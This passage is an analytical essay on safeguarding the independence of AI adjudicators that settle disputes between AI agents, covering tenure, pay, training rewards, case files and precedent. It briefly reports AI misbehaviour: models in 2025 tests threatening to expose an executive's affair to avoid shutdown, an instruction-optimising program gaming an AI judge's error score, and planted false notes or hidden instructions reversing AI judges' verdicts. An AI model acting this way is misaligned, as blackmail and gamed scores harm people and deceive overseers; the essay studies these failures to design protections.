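A state can also put pressure on a court by refusing to fill its seats. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization heard appeals in trade disputes. Its members served renewable terms, and appointments required consensus among the member states. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, and criticised rulings he had taken part in. *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication* (Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) describes how the United States kept blocking appointments, so the Appellate Body stopped functioning as members' terms ran out and nobody replaced them. Zimbabwe had used the same kind of veto to disable a southern African tribunal.

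Some courts avoid vacancies by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive. A pool of AI adjudicators could do the same, but a party that liked the current adjudicator could then block every successor. A safer rule would extend the old term by at most 60 days and then fill the place at random from a reserve list that the board approved in advance.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) concerned a court president whose term parliament cut short. In 2009 Hungary's parliament elected András Baka president of the Supreme Court for six years. He publicly criticised the next government's judicial reforms, including a lower retirement age that would force out 274 judges during 2012. In October 2011 a government official said that only the Supreme Court's name would change and that the law would provide no ground for replacing its president. A month later,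 members of parliament proposed ending Baka's term. It ended three and a half years early, on 1 January 2012, when the renamed court opened. The European court found that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression.

An operator could copy this move by closing "Arbitrator 3" and opening "Arbitrator 4" the next day. It could also introduce a general requirement, such as a minimum speed, that excludes a model it wants to remove. Tenure should therefore attach to the job of hearing a class of disputes, whatever the operator calls the service, and new technical requirements should apply only to later terms. Baka lost the presidency but remained a judge. Similarly, a model could stay on the list but receive no cases, which the parties could detect by counting assignments.

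### Whether a model responds to the threat

A Pennsylvania judge knows when the next vote is due, but a model hearing the hotel dispute has only its training, its instructions and the case file. It can't take into account that its term is about to end unless the operator gives it a memory of earlier cases or tells it about the term.

An adjudicator model might behave differently if it learned that hotels will decide whether it stays. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers worked as an email assistant at an invented company and read that an executive planned to shut them down. Some of them threatened to reveal the executive's affair. The tests deliberately left the models few other options, and they don't show that an adjudicator would favour hotels to keep its place. But they are a good reason to keep any mention of renewal or removal out of the case file.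 A designer can also test for the effect by running a few hundred old disputes twice, once with an added sentence saying that hotels will decide whether the model stays.

Selecting among candidate models can bias an adjudicator even if the prospect of replacement has no effect on how any model rules. Suppose an operator builds ten candidates for each new version and keeps the one that rules for hotels most often. If the candidates' rates of ruling for hotels vary around the current version's rate with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Each replacement then raises hotels' success rate by about three points, and four replacements raise it by about 12.

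That drift would take four years with yearly replacement and one year with quarterly replacement. Tenure for a model therefore mainly restrains the people who choose its successor, since a longer term gives them fewer chances to choose.

### What has to stay the same

Changing any part of the system that shapes rulings can amount to replacing the adjudicator. Tenure therefore has to cover the model's instructions, its tools and the documents it can search while deciding a case, as well as its weights, which store what it learned in training.

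| Part | A change that could alter the Portland ruling | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining teaches the model to read gaps in an order in the seller's favour | Keep one stored copy and publish its fingerprint |
| Instructions | A new line says that buyers bear the risk of vague orders | Publish the full text before the term begins |
| Tools | The operator removes a search tool that could show where the business usually sends its staff | List every tool and its version |
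| Retrieval data | Past rulings that refunded buyers disappear from the collection | Save a dated copy for each case |
| Settings and surrounding software | A lower limit on reading length cuts off the end of the buyer's log | Record the settings with each ruling |

Version pinning means running one exact version of the system for the whole term. It matters even when two versions look alike, because rulings can change between them, as they did between two versions of Claude. Each ruling should include a fingerprint of the whole set-up, so the parties can compare it with the fingerprint published at the start of the term.

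A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the operator ran that system. If the weights are open, an outsider can run the case again and check whether the ruling is the same, allowing for some random variation. With a closed model, the parties mostly have to trust the developer, who could also withdraw the version before the term ends. The board should get the developer's written promise to keep the version available until the adjudicator has finished its last case. If the developer won't promise this, the board should offer a shorter term or choose another model.

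Retrieval data can't stay frozen for the whole term, because laws change and courts issue new decisions. The operator can add documents on a published schedule and freeze the collection used for each case on the day the complaint arrives, so that neither side can benefit from changes made while the case is open.

### Choosing the length of the term

Larsson and colleagues found an average term of six years across 24 international courts. That would be too long for an adjudicator to keep the same language model, because the parties would keep upgrading the agents that argue their cases, and a better agent may be able to exploit weaknesses that its predecessor missed.

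Parties also learn from the rulings. Suppose a hotel chain with 20,000 disputes a year tries a new phrase in half of its filings. The table shows roughly how many disputes it would need for an 80% chance of detecting the phrase's effect with a standard statistical test, assuming a 50% success rate without the phrase. The last column assumes that each dispute is randomly assigned to one of 20 different models, so each model decides about 1,000 of the chain's disputes a year.

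| Gain from the phrase | Disputes needed | One adjudicator hears every case | One model in a pool of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 1 year | 20 years |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 8 weeks | 3 years |
| 10 points | 770 | 2 weeks | 9 months |

A one-year term looks reasonable for the pool because it would end soon after the chain discovered a ten-point trick and long before the chain could confirm a five-point one. For a single adjudicator, even a three-month term would be too long to prevent the chain from finding such tricks. These figures are optimistic, because a phrase that works on one model may work on others, and the chain could then combine its results across models.

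The protection disappears if the chain can rehearse privately on a copy of the model. Open weights make rehearsal easier, though they also make it easier to check that the operator has kept its promise. A term limit still restrains the operator but does little about rehearsal. Drawing the adjudicator after the complaint is filed helps more, since the chain has to write one filing for 20 models instead of tailoring it to one.

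The board should stagger replacements. If it replaces five of the 20 adjudicators every three months, each can serve for a year, and someone who corrupts one round of appointments gains only five allies, who would rarely hold a majority on a five-member panel. If it replaced all 20 at once, one corrupt round could compromise every panel. Staggering also makes a change in rulings easier to spot, because old and new models decide the same kinds of dispute at the same time.

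Non-renewal is harder to define for a model than for a judge. Barring a version from a second term achieves little if its operator can submit a slightly retrained copy, because the operator still earns its next contract by pleasing whoever grants it. A stricter rule would bar the operator from serving two terms in a row, but a market with only a few competent operators might not have enough replacements. Larsson and colleagues also worry that in human courts, single terms may discourage candidates and shift influence from judges to permanent staff, though they know of no study that has tested either effect.

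A compromise would make operators eligible to return if their new version passes the secret test disputes, and then draw lots among those that pass. Good performance would then count, as it did at the EU's Court of Justice, but a small lead in popularity with hotels would not. When the board applies the test, it shouldn't see how often each operator has ruled for buyers or for sellers.

Everyone should know an adjudicator's retirement date when its term begins, so that the operator can't time a retirement to follow an unwelcome ruling. But parties could exploit the date too, for example by holding back a complaint until a friendlier group of models takes over. To prevent this, software can draw the adjudicator from the list that was in force on the day of the booking. With a 30-day limit on complaints, the operator would need to keep an old version running for only a month after its term,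 plus the time needed to finish open cases.

### Removal and urgent repairs

Some faults can't wait for the end of a term. The rules should list them in advance:

- The operator concealed a tie to a party.
- The model's error rate on the secret test disputes exceeds a published limit.
- A security flaw lets a party control rulings, for example through hidden instructions in a filing.
- The operator can no longer run the approved version.

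As with challenges, the list should not include a low success rate for one side or a large number of complaints. It should also exclude disagreement with a particular ruling, which the losing party can appeal.

In most of the courts that Larsson and colleagues studied, only the other judges can remove a judge. At the European Court of Human Rights, this takes a two-thirds majority. Leaving removal to judges keeps governments out, though judges may be reluctant to act against a colleague. This would work badly for AI adjudicators, because their operators compete for cases and could gain by removing a rival. The board of buyers, sellers and outside experts is a better choice if removal requires two-thirds of its votes, including some from each side. The operator should see the evidence and be able to answer it, as the Canadian test of secure tenure requires for judges.

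The board may need to suspend the adjudicator while it considers the evidence. The suspension should expire after a few days unless the board votes to extend it. Without a time limit, a suspension could become a removal without a hearing.

Repairing a security flaw is often better than removing the model, but a repair can also conceal a change in how it rules. The operator should alter as little as possible. If filings contain hidden instructions, a filter that strips them out is safer than retraining the model. The board can then test the repair on past cases before anyone uses it:

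1. The board draws 500 old disputes that don't involve the flaw and keeps the selection secret from the operator.
2. The old and repaired versions each decide every dispute several times, since a model can give different answers to the same case.
3. The board counts the disputes in which the usual ruling changed and notes which side gained.
4. If many rulings changed, or most of the changes favour one side, the board rejects the repair.

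For example, if the repair changed 20 rulings, an even split would give each side 10. A split of 15 to 5 or worse would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the board should ask for an explanation. The board has to exclude disputes in which someone exploited the flaw, because a good repair ought to change those rulings. The operator should submit one repair at a time and keep a record of the others it tried. Otherwise, it could prepare ten repairs that all pass the test and submit the one that helps its best customer most.

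An attack in progress may leave no time to test a repair first. The operator could then install the repair immediately, notify the board the same day and label every ruling made with the untested version. If the repair later fails the test, the parties to those rulings should be able to have their disputes reheard at the operator's expense.

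## Separating the adjudicator's pay, training reward and operation from the parties

An operator with a fixed term can still depend on a party to the dispute. The hotel chain might pay the operator for each case, supply the business results used to train its model, or run the servers on which the adjudicator reads the evidence. Any of these would let the chain influence rulings without changing the appointment, the term or the approved version of the model.

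The evidence is best on money, because researchers have changed who pays a group of professionals and measured what those professionals then did.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

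*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, covering 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a new system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more and the least accurate earned less, with average pay unchanged.

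Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them just under it, but repeat measurements found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the arrangement, not from better auditors. If this carries over to AI, an operator's clean record in one market is weak evidence of how it will behave in another where a party to the dispute pays it.

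The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The worst polluters, which the regulator punishes hardest, made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Capping the top 0.5% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.14 standard deviations, so a few extreme readings account for part of it. Parties to agent disputes might respond similarly to a more reliable adjudicator. A seller's agent would have more reason to query an order for "Portland" if it couldn't count on a friendly ruling later.

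The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together and had too few factories to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool achieves little if the factory can still choose a lenient one, as does random assignment if the fee doesn't cover the work. A designer who copies only the flat fee therefore shouldn't expect an 80% improvement. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

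Low prices under the old system also explain some of the bad reports. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the readings.

The accuracy bonus transfers badly from inspectors to AI adjudicators, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney but no instrument can measure what a buyer meant by "Portland". If a second AI panel rehears the case, a bonus for matching its ruling rewards agreement, which may not mean accuracy. It would be safer to base the bonus on the secret test disputes.

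### A fee that ignores the winner

Under Stone's protocol, the losing side pays the arbitrators 2% of the transaction, with a minimum of 50 cents. In the $250 booking case, the arbitrators earn $5 whether the hotel or the business loses, so the fee gives them no reason to favor either.

Another rule in the draft could undo this by allowing forfeited filing fees to fund the arbitrator pool. The side that complains pays the fee and forfeits some or all of it if it loses. The table shows what the arbitrators as a group would receive from the booking dispute if all the forfeited money went to them.

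| Ruling on the buyer's complaint | 2% fee | Forfeited filing fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer wins | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Buyer loses but brought new evidence | $5 | $12.50 | $17.50 |
| Buyer loses and the complaint was frivolous | $5 | $25 | $30 |

The arbitrators would collect six times as much for calling a complaint frivolous as for upholding it. The incentive would be weaker than that ratio suggests, because the money would go to the whole pool and the draft says it could also fund a public dataset. Sending all of it to the dataset would remove the incentive.

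Even without forfeited fees, the arbitrators' income grows with the number and size of disputes. They earn $20 from a $1,000 dispute and $100,000 from 20,000 disputes like the booking case. This gives them an interest in rulings that encourage complaints. If panels routinely refunded 10% of the price on weak claims, a buyer would pay $25 to file, recover $12.50 of it and receive a $25 refund. After paying the arbitrators' $5, the buyer would be $7.50 better off for bringing a weak claim.

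Stone suggests limiting each principal's complaints to 0.5% of its transactions over 30 days. Taken literally, this means a business would need 200 transactions in that period before it could complain about one. The limit would suit large companies but shut out small buyers, who have the most to fear from a biased adjudicator.

A small levy on every transaction would separate the arbitrators' income from the number of disputes. Stone plans to revisit the filing fees if complaints rise above 5% of transactions or fall below 0.05%. At $5 a dispute, a levy of 25 cents per transaction would cover the higher rate, and a quarter of a cent would cover the lower one. The levy would go into a fund that pays a flat amount for each case and keeps any surplus in reserve. It would still bring in more money when trade grows, but no panel could increase that revenue by ruling in a particular way.

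### Who sets the pay and who can stop it

Whoever sets the levy and the flat fee could threaten to cut them. Canada faced this problem with judges in the 1990s, when Prince Edward Island, Manitoba and Alberta reduced provincial judges' pay. In its 1997 decision on these cuts, the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments may change judges' pay only after an independent commission has considered the change. A government may reject the commission's advice if it gives rational reasons, which a court can review. The Court also barred judges and governments from negotiating pay directly, and wanted commissions to meet regularly so that inflation couldn't erode salaries unnoticed.

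One judge, Gérard La Forest, dissented on the need for commissions. He thought a pay cut for all public employees raised no reasonable fear of pressure on judges. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg also objected that the ban on negotiation assumed judges might convict an innocent person for a small and uncertain raise.

Hogg's objection is weaker for AI adjudicators, because an operator can respond to money just by keeping the version of its model that brings in the most business. La Forest's point applies better to them. A pay cut for every operator in the pool is less suspicious than one aimed at an operator that has just ruled against a large customer.

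A commission can't protect an adjudicator's pay if the payer is free to withdraw. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents the board as one model for funding independent evaluators. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the board's first six years. A company owned by the trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees with fixed terms must consent before anyone can end a contract. These rules protect the money already in the trust and the people it employs, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

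An adjudicator can lose its income simply because its funder's priorities change. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the board. These changes may have reflected new priorities rather than punishment. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) reported that Meta had spent the past year dismantling much of its moderation system and handing the work to AI and users.

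The following month, the board's co-chair announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* (Carozza) that new money had secured the board's operations through 2028. Reuters put the sum at $13 million and noted that Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024. The two commitments may cover overlapping periods, so the difference between them doesn't measure the cut.

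The board has continued to criticise its funder. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of Brazil's elections. The board told Meta to enforce its election rules more openly and consistently, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). One would hope for this from a body with two years of funding in place. Similar criticism in 2028 would be stronger evidence of independence, because members may then be waiting for the next payment, and Pennsylvania's judges changed their sentencing as their own votes approached.

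Kalkar and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement for independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems against safety standards. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund in advance. A separate administrator would select the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of each evaluation, without seeing their findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

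All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they work in the field this money would support. Most of the bodies they describe don't exist yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status as verifiers, but it doesn't require AI companies to use them.

Their payment rule would work well for adjudicators. The administrator could apply it without knowing who won, by checking only that a panel had ruled on time, followed the procedure and answered both sides' main arguments.

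The fund also needs a reserve, because a large payer could threaten to leave. If the hotel chain pays 40% of the levy, a reserve equal to one year's spending would replace its contributions for two and a half years, even if costs stayed the same. The reserve would probably last longer, because the chain would take its disputes with it and costs would fall.

Companies can also pay an operator directly, rather than through the fund. A chain that pays $100,000 in levies might spend $2 million on the same operator's customer-service software. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for evaluators. The conflict check before each draw of adjudicators should also cover companies that buy an operator's other products, although this would exclude some of the largest AI companies from many cases.

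### Sharing a training reward with a party

Training can influence an AI adjudicator in much the same way that pay can influence a human one. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the score depends on a party's success, training pushes the model towards rulings that favour that party.

Suppose a hotel chain runs a team of agents that take bookings, answer complaints and adjudicate disputes. One of its executing agents mishandles a $250 booking, and the correct ruling would refund $175. The table shows how the adjudicator would score under four rewards.

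| What the score measures | Excuse the agent | Order the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars the team keeps | 250 | 75 |
| A fixed amount for each ruling | 5 | 5 |
| Number of complaints upheld | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with an answer experts settled in advance | 0 | 1 |

Under the shared reward, the adjudicator gains 175 points by excusing its teammate, so it has an incentive to protect the chain even if nobody instructs it to. The fixed reward removes this incentive but gives the adjudicator no reason to rule accurately. Counting upheld complaints produces the right ruling here, but it would also reward the adjudicator for refunding a buyer who had invented the complaint. Only the last score rewards the correct ruling whichever side deserves to win.

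Adding a penalty for errors to a shared reward is an expensive way to repair it. Suppose *w* is the weight of the team's income in the score, *G* is what the team gains from a wrong ruling, *p* is the chance that someone checks the case, and *B* is the penalty for an error. The correct ruling scores higher on average only if

pB > wG

With a gain of 175 and a 20% chance of a check, as in Gujarat, the penalty must exceed 875 points if the team's income counts in full. If income has a weight of 10%, it must still exceed 87.5 points. Removing the team's income from the score is much easier than finding a penalty large enough for every dispute.

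A shared reward may be hard to recognise. A developer might score the whole team on how many complaints it closes without human help, and an adjudicator could raise that score by dismissing complaints quickly. Customer ratings are also risky, because the chain can rate 20,000 rulings a year while most buyers rate one or none.

A badly chosen score can also favor instructions that make a judge useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that kept rewriting an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the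 new instructions.

In another of Wahi's systems, a single wrong reference answer led the program to delete correct rules about legal compliance. These examples come from one engineer's work, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. Wahi's remedy is to let no part of a system both judge and act, and to let simple mechanical checks overrule a model's approval.

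The company that trains the executing agents shouldn't train or score the adjudicator that rules on them. The adjudicator's trainer should use disputes that experts have already decided and hold some back for testing. Errors in favour of buyers and errors in favour of sellers should count equally. If sellers deserve to win 90% of the training disputes, a model that always rules for sellers would be right 90% of the time. The trainer can avoid rewarding this bias by measuring accuracy separately for the disputes each side should win and averaging the two figures, which would give that model only 50%.

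### Paying jurors to agree

Kleros, the blockchain arbitration service, has no list of correct answers, so it pays jurors for agreeing with one another. Jurors deposit Kleros's own token, and those who vote with the majority earn a fee and share the deposits the minority loses. The idea is that jurors who can't coordinate will vote for the truth because they expect others to do the same.

This payment doesn't directly favour either party, but it rewards a juror for predicting the other votes. Suppose a juror on a panel of three reads the whole file and finds, deep in the log, that the buyer is right. The juror thinks the other two will skim the file, and that each has an 80% chance of voting for the seller. A vote for the buyer would then be in the majority 36% of the time, and a vote for the seller 96% of the time. If voting with the majority earns $1 and voting against it costs $1, the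 juror would lose an average of 28 cents by voting honestly and earn an average of 92 cents by voting for the seller.

Appeals to larger juries reduce this problem, because a juror can hope that a later jury will read the file more carefully. But the payment would be riskier with AI jurors. Models that share habits can predict one another well, and an operator that trained its model on this reward would teach it to follow the others. A seller could then benefit from making its case look strong at first glance, even if the log contradicted it.

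Voting by token holders can also let people decide cases in which they have money at stake. Holders of UMA tokens vote on disputed facts, including the results of some bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and they can bet on the same questions themselves. In March 2025, a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States paid out as "yes", although the two countries hadn't signed one. Traders accused a large UMA holder of swinging the vote. The accusation doesn't prove that this person had bet on the result, but UMA's design allowed voters to do so, and anonymous accounts made it hard to check whether they had.

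An AI adjudicator has no investments of its own, but its operator may. An operator that owns shares in the hotel chain, or lends it money, gains when the chain wins, so the conflict check should cover the operator's investments too.

### What reaches the adjudicator during a case

Whoever runs the adjudicator can also influence a ruling through the case file. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check another agent's work, then added a single false note. In one test, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. In a second run, the note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows, but deferred to the expert, scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

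Brown and colleagues tested four judges on five sets of tasks. The false note reversed up to 40% of a judge's otherwise correct verdicts. In most of their reversals, the two Claude models investigated properly and stated the correct conclusion before overriding it. These two models changed their verdicts more often in cases they had investigated more, perhaps partly because difficult cases can lead to both more investigation and more doubt.

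A note claiming that a fault existed moved the judge far more than a note asking it to check for one. Confident wording had more effect than cautious wording, and a note from an expert had more effect than one from another AI judge. Even a note from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work led the judge to change about 10% of its correct verdicts.

The note also had about twice as much effect in the system prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions, or at the end of the file as it did in the middle of the record. The operator controls both the system prompt and the end of the file. A hotel chain running its own adjudicator could add that its support team had reviewed the complaint and found it groundless. It might do this in good faith, since many companies screen complaints before passing them on.

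A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also cut helpful ones, in which a note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues consider this loss a serious drawback, but it matters less for an adjudicator that is usually right. Suppose it would rule correctly in 900 of 1,000 disputes, and each file contains a note contradicting its ruling. Without the warning, the notes would overturn 162 correct rulings and fix 30 wrong ones, compared with 45 and 12 with it. These figures may overstate the warning's benefit, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

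Keeping other people's conclusions out of the file would be safer. A reviewer who notices something useful could submit it as a question, such as whether the order names a state, because requests to check had much less effect on the judge. An appeal needs the same care because the first ruling is itself a confident note from an authority, so the appeal panel could record its own view of the evidence before reading it.

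### Computing budgets, shared records and private contact

The adjudicator also needs enough computing power to read the evidence. Stone's draft allows up to 10 MB of it, or roughly 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If reading a million tokens costs $1, reading all of it once costs $2.50. Five arbitrators sharing the $5 fee would get $1 each, so they would lose money by reading everything, as with the underpriced audits in Gujarat.

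The fund should pay for computing separately, at cost, from a budget that nobody can use for anything else. Unspent money would return to the fund, because an operator that keeps what it doesn't spend profits from skimping, however large the flat fee is. The administrator should set the budget for each type of dispute before anyone knows the parties, and reserve an equal share for reading each side's evidence. Otherwise, the chain could submit thousands of pages and leave too little of the budget for reading the buyer's log.

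Both sides should be able to see everything the adjudicator sees, including its full instructions, any summary that other software prepared, and the results of every search it makes. Search results are easy to overlook. A hotel could publish a web page saying experts had found its booking terms clear, and the adjudicator might find the page and trust it. If the software shows both sides the search results before the ruling, the buyer can point out who wrote the page.

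The rules should also ban private contact about a case between a party and the adjudicator or its operator. All messages, including technical questions and requests for more time, should go through the shared record. An operator's staff will sometimes need to talk to a large customer about a broken connection, so the operator should log those conversations and keep the staff involved away from the model's instructions and case files.

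An adjudicator that keeps notes between disputes can carry private contact from one case into another. A remark the hotel made privately in March could affect a ruling in June involving a different buyer, who would have no chance to answer it. Wahi's system avoids a similar problem by starting most of its agents afresh each time and keeping lasting information in documents that people can read. An adjudicator could likewise begin every case with an empty memory and learn about earlier disputes only from published rulings.

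## Making past rulings binding

An adjudicator that starts every case with an empty memory can still rule consistently if it must either follow published past rulings, called precedents, or explain why they don't apply. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares judges with language models, quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's point that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. The same constraint makes it harder for anyone to steer the judge.

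Suppose panels have refunded 70% of the price whenever an order left out the state. A panel that refunds only 40% to a hotel chain's customer on the same facts would have to explain the difference. Without the earlier rulings, 40% might look like a reasonable judgment call, and nobody could tell it from a favour to the chain. Precedent also helps an operator resist pressure from its largest customer for better results, because the operator can reply that a different ruling would break a published rule and that other customers would notice.

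Precedent does not correct a rule that was biased from the start and can make it last longer, so it matters whose rulings bind. American courts follow the courts above them and, less strictly, their own past decisions. If AI panels had to follow a higher body, whoever appointed that body would influence every case below it. If they had to follow one another's rulings instead, influence would be spread across many randomly drawn panels, but the earliest panels would have more of it than the rest.

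A duty to cite past rulings is weaker than a duty to follow them, since a panel can cite a ruling and then decide the opposite way. Caputo also notes a doctrine between the two, *jurisprudence constante*, under which courts in some civil-law countries treat a rule as settled only after a long series of similar decisions. That would suit AI panels because one bad ruling couldn't bind everyone.

### A procedure, and two vague orders

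A workable system needs five steps:

1. The panel publishes the facts it relied on, its holding (the rule that decided the case) and its reasons, with the parties' names masked.
2. The keeper of the collection indexes the ruling by the facts that mattered.
3. When a new dispute arrives, software retrieves the closest rulings and shows them to both sides, who can add others.
4. The panel records its own view of the case, then reads the earlier rulings. It follows each relevant one or distinguishes it, which means naming a difference in the facts that undercuts the earlier reasons.
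5. A panel that thinks a holding is wrong refers the question to a larger panel. Only the larger panel can overrule, and it must publish its reasons.

The panel records its own view first because, as Brown's experiments showed, AI judges defer too readily to earlier verdicts.

Suppose that, after the Portland ruling, a business asks its agent for a $300 room in "London" without naming a country. The agent books a room in London, Ontario, but the business wanted one in England. Applying the 70% refund from the Portland ruling would return $210.

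The panel might distinguish the Portland case because far fewer people would read "London" as the city in Ontario. But that difference could justify either a larger or a smaller refund. If the Portland panel refunded 70% because the buyer's real intention counts most, the London buyer has a stronger case, since the intention was more obvious. If the panel was dividing a loss that nobody had carelessly caused, the London buyer has a weaker case, because its own agent made an unreasonable choice. The Portland panel found both that the agent chose reasonably and that the business wanted Oregon, so it needed to say which finding mattered more to rule out one of these readings.

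Suppose the London panel adopts the second reading and refunds 40%, or $120. It holds that a buyer bears most of the loss when its own agent picks an unlikely meaning. Later panels then have two rules, and they can use booking records to check which meaning of a place name is unlikely. A panel could not distinguish Portland merely because the London hotel is in Canada or belongs to a larger chain, since neither fact affects the reasons.

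### What Stone's draft requires

Stone's protocol indexes every signed ruling by order template fingerprint, claim type, result, arbitrator and time. Arbitrators must search the index for rulings on similar templates and either cite or distinguish them. Stone applies the rule to the Portland case, which later arbitrators must address when an order has a similar gap about location.

They would struggle to find it. A fingerprint changes completely when one character of the text changes, so two templates with the same gap have unrelated fingerprints. Finding similar orders takes a search by meaning, which Stone has postponed to the next version of the protocol, so the duty to search takes effect before the tool it requires is available. The claim type doesn't help much either, because the index uses the label on the complaint. The business filed its complaint as a quality mismatch, but the panel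 decided that the real problem was an ambiguous order.

A signed ruling also contains only a fingerprint of its reasons. The fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the text, but a later panel can't read the reasons from it, and the draft doesn't require anyone to publish them. The software that checks a ruling before releasing the money doesn't look for citations, so a panel could ignore every earlier ruling and its order would still go through. When an appeal replaces a ruling, the old and new rulings both stay in the collection, and no index field marks the old one as overturned.

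Stone plans to collect rulings from the start, so that a later search system will have rulings to search. If arbitrators make fewer than 100 searches by the third month of the pilot, Stone will reconsider the plan. That target measures use, but a better one would measure how often panels found the rulings that experts considered relevant.

Most of these gaps are easy to close. The draft could require public reasons and add fields for the facts, the holding and whether a later panel has overturned it. It could also have the payment software reject any ruling that doesn't list the precedents considered.

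### Whether models follow precedent

The procedure is pointless if past rulings don't affect what a model decides. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved much like the model.

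Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide or by telling it to consider sympathy. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary treats this as a weakness, since experienced judges may know when following precedent would be unjust. An adjudicator of hotel bookings needs that skill less, and a model that ignores sympathy is harder for a party to sway by appealing to it, but such a model would also apply a bad precedent without hesitation.

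Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. A panel's statement that it followed the Portland ruling is therefore weak evidence that it did.

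The main evidence on the other side comes from Katz and Zamir (2026). *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Being given precedents or required to write reasons affected the humans' decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and they ignored the law when told to be just.

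The two findings may be compatible. In the war crimes case, precedent helped to determine what the law was. Katz and Zamir's models may already have been applying a written rule rigidly, leaving little for a precedent to change. If so, precedent would matter most where the written rules don't settle the question, as with an order that just says "Portland".

A designer can test whether the model follows precedent, rather than guess, by giving it the same dispute three times: with the Portland ruling in the file, without it, and with the ruling altered to refund 30% instead of 70%. If the refund barely changes, the model is citing precedents without following them.

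Models may also be fairly consistent without any precedent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and received different settings and prompts. Katz and Zamir likewise found much less variation among models than among humans. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit to interpret contracts and statutes for judges.

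Precedent can still provide continuity when the models change, which agreement between models doesn't. In the Lemon test, for example, the newer version of Claude applied the burden of proof more strictly than the older one. A binding ruling on that burden would have given both versions the same standard, provided they followed it.

### What biased adjudicators do to the rules

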